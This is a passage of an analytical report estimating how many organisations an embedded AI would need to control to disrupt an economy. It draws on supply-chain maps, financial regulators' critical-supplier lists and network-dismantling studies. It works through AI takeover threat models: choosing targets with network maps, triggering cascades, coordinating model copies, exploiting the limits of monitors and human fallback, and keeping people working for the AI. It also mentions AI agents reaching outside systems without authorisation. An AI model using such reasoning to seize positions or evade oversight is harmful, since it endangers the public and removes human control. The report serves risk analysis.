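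Real supply chains have more stages. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the developer that trains a model from the deployers that adapt it for a purpose, the user, and the people affected by the results. A bank that buys fraud-detection software may therefore rely on a developer it has never dealt with, as a carmaker may rely on a resin maker three tiers away.

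The different counts also correspond to different risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the risk that one widely adopted model fails everywhere at once from the risk of building AI into institutions such as the police or the financial system. The first depends mostly on how few providers there are, and the second on what the institutions let the AI decide.

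### The companies behind AI

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* is the most detailed public map of the providers. The researchers started with 36 large model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and searched Google for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. The resulting network had about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they dropped those that appeared fewer than three times.

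| Organisation | Links of all the main kinds | Supply links only | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 426 | 1,773 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 275 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 331 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 311 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 236 | 1,598 |
| Databricks | 295 | 65 | 1,419 |

Google has the highest degree and betweenness, OpenAI the highest PageRank, and NVIDIA the most organisations within two steps downstream. But that last measure barely separates the leaders from the rest. Databricks, a data-software company, has only 22% as many links as Google but 80% as many organisations within two steps downstream, presumably because a single link to a hub puts all the hub's customers within that range.

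The researchers also used SpringRank, a method that ranks organisations higher the further upstream they are. When it was applied to supply links, the chipmaker TSMC came first, although it is not among the 15 organisations with the most links. Governments and corporate buyers such as Uber came last. As with car parts, counting links can miss a supplier that better-known ones depend on.

The researchers measured concentration by squaring each company's share of all relationships and adding the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same sum.

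| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the best-connected 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

They conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures disagree. The share held by the top 10% has tended to grow, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which means relationships are spreading across more companies. Both can happen if the group of large companies expands while small ones join even faster. The second trend matters more for counting important suppliers, and it suggests there are more of them than before.

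### What the map leaves out

The map is densest around model developers because every search began with one. A power company's purchase of control software from a specialist would appear only if a document from one of these searches mentioned it. The map therefore can't show whether model developers matter more to the economy than other suppliers do.

The choice of starting points doesn't explain all of the concentration. If the searches had found the same number of relationships for each of the 36 developers, and fewer for everyone else, the equivalent number for models would have been at least 36. It was 28, so a few companies stand out even among the developers.

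Some of that concentration may reflect fame, because the researchers used only public documents, mostly in English, so private contracts are missing and companies that attract journalists appear more often. They also counted a relationship once for every month in which a document reported it. Documents linked Microsoft and OpenAI through investment in 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39, so this one pair could count 134 times. The researchers suspect that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration.

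A check of 50 randomly chosen relationships confirmed 45 in every detail. One had the wrong status, and the researchers could not check the other four. The recorded links are therefore mostly real, but the check did not measure how many real links are missing. In the earlier experiments, missing nodes weakened the targeted removals much more than false links did.

The researchers also looked for chokepoints by dividing the network into communities and counting each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google had 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of such organisations, but they did not test this by removing any of them. More than half of all links cross between communities, so many routes would remain if any one organisation were removed.

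In the chips and computing part of the network, NVIDIA had 165 neighbours in other communities, and AMD was next with 48. In the models part, OpenAI had 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. NVIDIA therefore looks harder to replace than any model developer, although a firm that has built its work around one model could still need months to switch.

### Customers with the same suppliers

Some of the best evidence on users comes from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their third survey of AI in November 2024. According to Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), about three-quarters of firms already used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. The three most frequently named cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud suppliers, while the top three model suppliers accounted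 for 44% of mentions of model suppliers.

These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much they relied on it. A bank that named four model suppliers might be able to replace any of them within a day, or it might depend on one for its whole lending business. The 44% figure therefore doesn't mean that 44% of firms would stop working if three developers withdrew their models.

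The survey is also two years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. Later official statements repeat the concern but don't measure it again. According to Shelby, in April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible systemic risk, and in January 2026 an FCA review raised concerns about finance's dependence on a few dominant AI infrastructure providers. In July 2026, the FCA's chief executive said that the same providers serve thousands of firms, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

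The supply-chain map gives some support to the survey's ranking of cloud above models. In its data, which run to October 2026, chips and computing are again more concentrated than models. The two sources measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether either kind of dependence has grown.

### How much authority AI has

In the 2024 survey, most uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, accounted for about 17% of uses, and the fully autonomous uses may not have relied on them. A large share of AI in finance was older, more specialised software, which no developer of general-purpose models would control.

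Reed and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without a person's approval. AI agents can have it for a wide range of tasks. The user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means, which can include using other software, recruiting other AI systems, starting transactions and making payments. An agent told to keep a warehouse stocked might choose the supplier, the quantity and the delivery date. It would hold a much stronger position than a system that only recommends an order, although counting each system's customers would not show the difference.

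An AI that formally only gives advice can also have more influence than that role suggests. Reed and colleagues warn that people may stop exercising independent judgement and approve whatever the system suggests. A loan officer who has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. The officer formally makes every decision, but the AI may in effect make most of them. The officer can still start refusing its recommendations at any time, which is an important limit on the AI's power.

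Legal responsibility gives firms a reason to keep that option. Reed and colleagues argue that the regulated firm should remain primarily responsible even when an agent acts unpredictably. But they also cite the FCA's Mills Review, which warns that regulators may not be able to find a person responsible for what an AI system does, or that this person may not be able to exercise "meaningful human control". If firms can escape blame for an agent's actions, they have less reason to limit its authority.

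An AI system with authority can do damage without refusing to work. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose firm begins lending to a new type of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so outage monitoring software detects no problem, but the scores gradually become less accurate. Rules limiting downtime would not catch this. Shelby also argues that the teams that check whether AI is fair and accurate rarely share records with those that plan for disruption. As a result, a firm may not know which of its essential services depend on a particular model.

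The 2% figure can't be applied to other industries, because delegation takes different forms there. In transport, a self-driving vehicle acts without human approval, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for such vehicles and their operators. But the software that drives a lorry doesn't necessarily control what the lorry carries or whom it serves. The system that assigns deliveries would hold a more important position in a logistics network than the driving software.

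The supply-chain map records 161 model-supply relationships involving American federal agencies and 84 involving the armed forces, counting repeat reports in different months separately. These records show that governments obtain AI, but not what it may decide. The same contract could cover an assistant that summarises letters or a system that decides benefit claims. Likewise, a list of power companies that use AI would not show in how many control rooms AI can change the electricity supply without an operator's consent.

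Access can also go beyond an assigned position, since AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026.

### Suppliers that regulators call critical

Financial regulators already score banks by the harm their failure would do, and they have begun to list critical technology suppliers as well. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The European Union's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has criteria that include how much disruption a large failure would cause, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

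| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 9 | 19 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 (all nine) | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

*Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the first four British designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and that the Treasury added the other five on 17 November. The EU total comes from *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (National Law Review), published after the July round. The EU examples come from the list that the European authorities issued in November 2025.

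Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but the British designations apply to the subsidiaries that sell their cloud services. Wraight reports that oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system. A model doesn't come under supervision just because the same corporate group also runs a designated cloud.

The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the list is only weak evidence that the financial sector could operate without them. The Treasury expects the list to stay small, but it adds suppliers in rounds. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that the sector relies on most. After the July round, the committee said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use expands, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

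AI developers also depend on some of the companies on these lists. A cloud company can stop a model that runs on its computers by withdrawing service, so it may have leverage over the AI rather than the reverse. To hold the cloud company's position, an AI system would have to control the company's operations, not just run on its computers. Customers can reduce this dependence by using several clouds. Form3 told Wraight's publication that it does so to keep payments moving when one has trouble.

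Designation gives regulators information and some powers. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries of foreign groups, and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. In autumn 2026, the European authorities warned that finance's dependence on technology suppliers outside the European Economic Area could worsen the effects of geopolitical crises, according to Politis' *Χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα*.

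A separate EU law, the AI Act, does single out AI models, but mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that signal systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this could miss smaller systems that critical infrastructure depends on and include large models that few institutions rely on. For example, a small program that can disconnect part of a power grid might fall below the threshold, even though a much larger chatbot with no authority over anything would exceed it.

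## Estimating how many positions an embedded AI would need

Deployment figures show where AI systems work. Judging whether those systems hold enough positions to matter also requires an estimate of how many positions an embedded AI would need. A brief search of preprints and the web found no published estimate, but it did not cover the literature on AI-enabled coups, which may contain one.

The nearest published figures count available AI labour, not positions held. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post, Holden Karnofsky argues that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. A reply, *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, whose author claims no special expertise, finds an AI takeover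 plausible but questions whether the argument needs so many copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* addresses a similar question about today's systems.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) measures scenarios by the damage they would do. In one scenario, AI systems destabilise power grids, and the paper assumes that 5–15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, or about 82 to 246 terawatt-hours. It doesn't show how many control rooms the AI systems would have to run to cause a loss of that size.

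### A worked estimate for 10,000 organisations

The following estimate is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. It applies the removal shares from earlier experiments to an imaginary economy of 10,000 organisations.

The function at stake is these organisations' ability to do business with one another, directly or through others. It counts as lost when no connected group contains more than 1,000 of them. This is a crude stand-in for a working economy, but it matches the target in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the largest source of comparable figures. A position is one organisation in which an AI system runs something so essential that the organisation stops dealing with its partners if the AI refuses to work.

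| How the positions are chosen | Median share removed in the benchmark | Positions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With a full map, using CoreHD | 10.7% | 1,070 |
| By number of links, from a fixed list | 20.0% | 2,000 |
| At random | 77.3% | 7,730 |

An AI system that knows only how many partners each organisation has needs 930 more positions than one with a full map, and one that knows nothing about the network needs 6,660 more.

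These shares come from networks that may not resemble an economy. Of the benchmark's six economic and financial networks, three have fewer than 1,000 nodes and none has between 10,000 and 100,000. The networks also never repair themselves.

Timing matters because organisations can replace AI systems that stop working. Suppose the AI systems in the 1,070 organisations stop work at a rate of 100 organisations a day, and each organisation takes five days to install a replacement. No more than about 500 are out of action at once, so the network never reaches the target. To reach it, the AI systems would have to stop at nearly the same time, or the organisations would have to recover much more slowly.

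Rerouting also raises the count, because customers of a stopped organisation look for new partners. How much it rises depends on how many links they can add. In the earlier million-node example, raising the minimum number of links per node from one to two increased the number of removals needed about sevenfold, but those extra links were in place before the attack.

Even after these adjustments, 1,070 is only an estimate of the positions needed to disrupt the network. An AI system might need just one position to extract money from a single employer, if the employer can't replace the system and knows it is making a demand. Steering every organisation separately could take far more positions than breaking the network. The star, for example, falls apart without its hub but takes nine inputs to control. At the 82% share Liu and colleagues found for American corporate ownership, controlling 10,000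 organisations would take 8,200 inputs.

### Adoption is not targeting

AI developers sell to customers who want their products and can pay for them. Unless those customers are also the ones that hold the network together, widespread adoption does much less damage than the figure of 1,070 suggests.

Suppose one developer's AI runs essential functions in 1,070 of the 10,000 organisations, chosen at random. If all those systems refused to work, about 8,650 organisations would still be connected in a homogeneous network with a mean degree of four. Only about 280 organisations would be cut off in addition to the 1,070 that stopped.

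With 4,000 random customers, the developer would have nearly four times as many positions as the best method needs, but still far fewer than 7,730. Only about 430 of those customers would belong to any particular dismantling set of 1,070. This assumes that every customer gives the AI full authority. If only 5% did, as in the earlier example of a developer with 400 customers, the AI would hold 200 positions, about 21 of them in the set.

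Large organisations may adopt AI sooner than small ones, which would make adoption more like targeting the best-connected nodes. In the earlier log-normal network of 10,000 nodes, the breakdown threshold was 19% for removing the best-connected nodes first and 89% for random failure. If the chance of adoption is proportional to an organisation's number of links, the same theory gives a threshold of about 42%, or 4,200 positions. If large organisations are also slower to give AI real authority, the threshold rises back towards 89%.

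### Three suppliers and thousands of positions

The number needed is much smaller if one counts suppliers instead of organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers serve 40%, 25% and 15% of the 10,000 organisations, with no shared customers and with customers spread at random across the network. Together they serve 8,000 organisations, slightly more than the 7,730 needed to break up the network when organisations are chosen at random, so three suppliers could be enough.

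However, all three developers' systems would have to stop at the same time, and about 97% of their customers would have to depend on them for something essential. If only a quarter did, the three suppliers would account for 2,000 positions. Any two of these developers serve at most 6,500 organisations, so their systems would fall short of 7,730 positions even with full authority in every organisation. The same event can be described as involving three suppliers or 7,730 positions, but the first description makes it sound much easier to bring about.

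*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses what shared suppliers would mean for banks and other financial firms. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system writing in their own names, start from the point that a shared fault can't be diversified away. Suppose 1,000 banks each run a separate model with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year, and the faults are independent. About ten banks have a fault each year. If all 1,000 use the same model, most years pass without a fault, but about once a century every bank has one at the same time, and adding more banks doesn't reduce that risk.

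They then consider an attacker who can strike either one customer or the shared supplier. In a simplified form of their result, the supplier is the better target once its number of customers exceeds

(cost of attacking the supplier − cost of attacking one customer + gain from one customer) / gain per customer reached through the supplier

The cost of attacking the supplier includes the expected punishment. If each customer is worth €1 million to the attacker, and an attack costs €0.2 million against one customer and €100 million against the supplier, the threshold is 100.8 customers. The supplier is therefore the better target once it has 101 customers. Doubling the cost of attacking the supplier raises the threshold to about 201.

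The result depends on the assumption that the attacker's gain grows with the number of customers while the cost of attacking stays fixed. If a supplier spent more on security as it grew, so that attacking it cost €2 million per customer, an attack would never pay in this example. Nagaraj and Lee state this assumption. They also describe all their figures as illustrative, so the model can't show whether any real supplier has passed the threshold.

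The model covers accidents and outside attackers, not an AI with aims of its own. An outsider has to break into the supplier, while a misaligned AI would already be running at every customer. In both cases one cause can reach many positions at once, which supports counting suppliers when the danger is a shared fault. But the model treats the attacker's gain as a sum over customers, so it doesn't show how many customers must stop before the financial system stops working.

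### Would the copies act together?

Positions held by copies of one model add up only if the copies refuse at the same time, which would be unlikely if each copy decided independently. If 1,070 copies each had an independent 99.9% chance of joining a refusal, all of them would join only about 34% of the time.

However, copies of one model aren't independent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems with the same models, data, instructions or operating conditions can make correlated errors without deliberate coordination. A bad update could stop every copy in an afternoon, so shared faults are enough for disruption. To bargain, the copies would also have to make consistent demands and resume work when someone met those demands, even though their employers could give them conflicting instructions or different information.

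### Human approval and fallback

Removal studies treat a node as either present or gone, but a person can often overrule an AI system or do its work. This fallback matters most when the network would otherwise be close to breaking. If a tenth of the 1,070 chosen organisations could return to manual work immediately, 107 would keep operating. The network would then probably hold together, because the smallest dismantling sets contain few nodes beyond those needed to break the network.

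Widespread fallbacks could make the target impossible to reach. If more than about 23% of the 10,000 organisations, scattered at random, could work without AI, then AI systems that refused at all the others would still stop fewer than the 77.3% that random removal requires in the median network. Choosing positions more carefully would not help, because every available position would already be in use.

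That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the economy would have stopped. The connectivity target measures only fragmentation, not the direct loss of the organisations that the AI systems shut down. If failure meant that one organisation in five had stopped, any 2,000 positions would be enough, and the network's structure would not matter.

Formal approval may also protect less than it seems to. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to disconnect an AI system but be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. Reviewers also need enough information, competence and time to refuse an action. A count of positions should therefore include some systems that officially only make recommendations, and exclude some autonomous systems that staff could replace within an hour.

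Nagaraj and Lee argue that a monitor can't stop an action that takes effect instantly, because it detects the action too late. This matters when people can't undo the action, as with a completed payment. If a system takes such actions once every 100 years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%, however many monitors are watching. This assumes that monitoring doesn't change how often the system attempts them. A compulsory delay before payments become final would give people time to intervene, and withdrawing the system's permission to make payments would remove the risk.

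### Smaller sets that existing methods miss

A very capable AI system might find a much smaller dismantling set than CoreHD does, but the benchmark provides little evidence of this so far. The lowest median among its 30 methods was 9.9%, or 990 positions in the example, from a method that combines the results of many randomised attempts. That method finished only 64% of the networks, so the figure may overstate its performance. Yang and colleagues also found that more computation did not improve results in their experiments.

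In homogeneous networks, the best methods already come close to the theoretical minimum, so they have little room for improvement. They may not come as close in real networks. On the email network described earlier, CoreHD needed about a twentieth as many removals as collective influence, and nobody has shown that this is the smallest number possible.

A capable AI system is more likely to reduce the number of positions it needs by using better information than by solving the same problem more cleverly. CoreHD doesn't use data on stocks, spare capacity or which inputs a factory can't do without. An AI system that handled purchasing for many firms could have all of this data and use it to look for the organisations whose loss would stop production, rather than those whose loss would split the network.

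A single position can be very important for some functions. Eisenbach and colleagues (2022), cited by Nagaraj and Lee, estimated that impairing any one of the five most active banks in the American wholesale payment system would affect 38% of the network on average. Those five can be identified by their activity, without an advanced algorithm. An AI system would still have to control payments inside one of them, and that bank's customers and the central bank could respond.

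### Cascades from a few positions

If failures spread, the AI needs only enough positions to start them. In the power-flow simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing ten well-chosen nodes, between 0.7% and 3% of a regional grid, blacked out 72% of demand on average. The same shares of 10,000 organisations would be 70 to 300 positions, though payments and deliveries don't spread through an economy the way electricity spreads through a grid.

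Nagaraj and Lee model a different kind of cascade, in which one compromised AI agent can compromise others. If each agent would compromise 1.5 others on average in a large random network, about 58% of the agents belong to a group in which an outbreak can reach every member. An outbreak that starts at a random agent reaches about 34% of the network on average, because it often starts outside this group. An attacker who chooses a starting point inside the group reaches 58%.

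Dividing the agents into ten isolated segments reduces the damage from one starting point to about 5.8%. But an attacker can still reach 58% by starting an outbreak in each segment, which takes ten positions. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend separate networks, credentials and supply chains for each segment. The division offers almost no protection if one stolen password opens all ten.

Cascades are the strongest reason to think that 1,070 could be too high. But they depend on conditions that a map of links doesn't show, such as how close each organisation is to its limits and whether staff can halt the spread. An AI system that relied on a cascade would need fewer positions but much more knowledge of the network's current state.

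### The assumptions that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time from the starting estimate of 1,070. The email and citation figures are a little high for comparison because they use the stricter target of 1% instead of 10%.

| Changed assumption | Positions |
|---|---|
| None | 1,070 |
| The best median method in the benchmark | 990 |
| Positions chosen by number of links | 2,000 |
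| Positions chosen at random | 7,730 |
| A network as fragile as the email network | 40 |
| A network as robust as the citation network | 3,910 |
| Failure means that a fifth of organisations stop | 2,000, chosen in any way |
| Failure means a 23% loss of output, spreading as in the Hungarian model | 1 |
| More than 23% of organisations, at random, have a fallback | Target out of reach |

Among the best methods, the choice of algorithm hardly changes the number of positions needed. Choosing positions at random instead of with a full map multiplies the number by about seven, and the type of network changes it by a factor of almost 100. The number depends most on what counts as failure and whether damage spreads from one organisation to the next. Under Diem and colleagues' assumptions about Hungary, a single well-placed firm is enough, at least until its customers adapt.

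Better dismantling methods would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. It would help far more to know how quickly organisations replace a supplier, which inputs they can't work without, and how many could still operate if their AI systems stopped.

### Disruption and lasting control

None of these figures is the number of positions that an AI would need to take power permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish severe disruption from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of meaningful human influence. They divide the probability of reaching at least one of these outcomes into two parts:

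P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe leads to permanent loss. The first part is then 0.5%. If AI systems took over more critical positions and the chance of a catastrophe doubled, this part would rise to 1%, provided recovery remained just as likely. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give none. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that either part is large, but it does show why a count of positions that would cause a catastrophe isn't an estimate of the risk to humanity's future.

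The second part covers gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any network breaking. AI would have to fill nearly all positions, so a dismantling set is the wrong thing to count.

An economy that hasn't recovered after five years may still recover later, so a claim that the damage is permanent needs separate evidence. To stay in power, an AI system that stopped 1,070 organisations would have to keep preventing people from replacing it, rebuilding their connections or learning to work without it.

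An embedded AI would also have to keep itself running. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes what self-sufficient AI systems would have to do, from mining quartz to etching chips, and expects this to be a fairly late milestone. They suggest forecasting an easier one, the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AI systems. Until that number is very small, an AI that breaks up the economy risks cutting off its own electricity, repairs and replacement parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* likewise treats how easily a misaligned system can use human labour as important to how much power it could gain. Lasting control would therefore require positions that keep people working for the AI, which removal experiments don't count.
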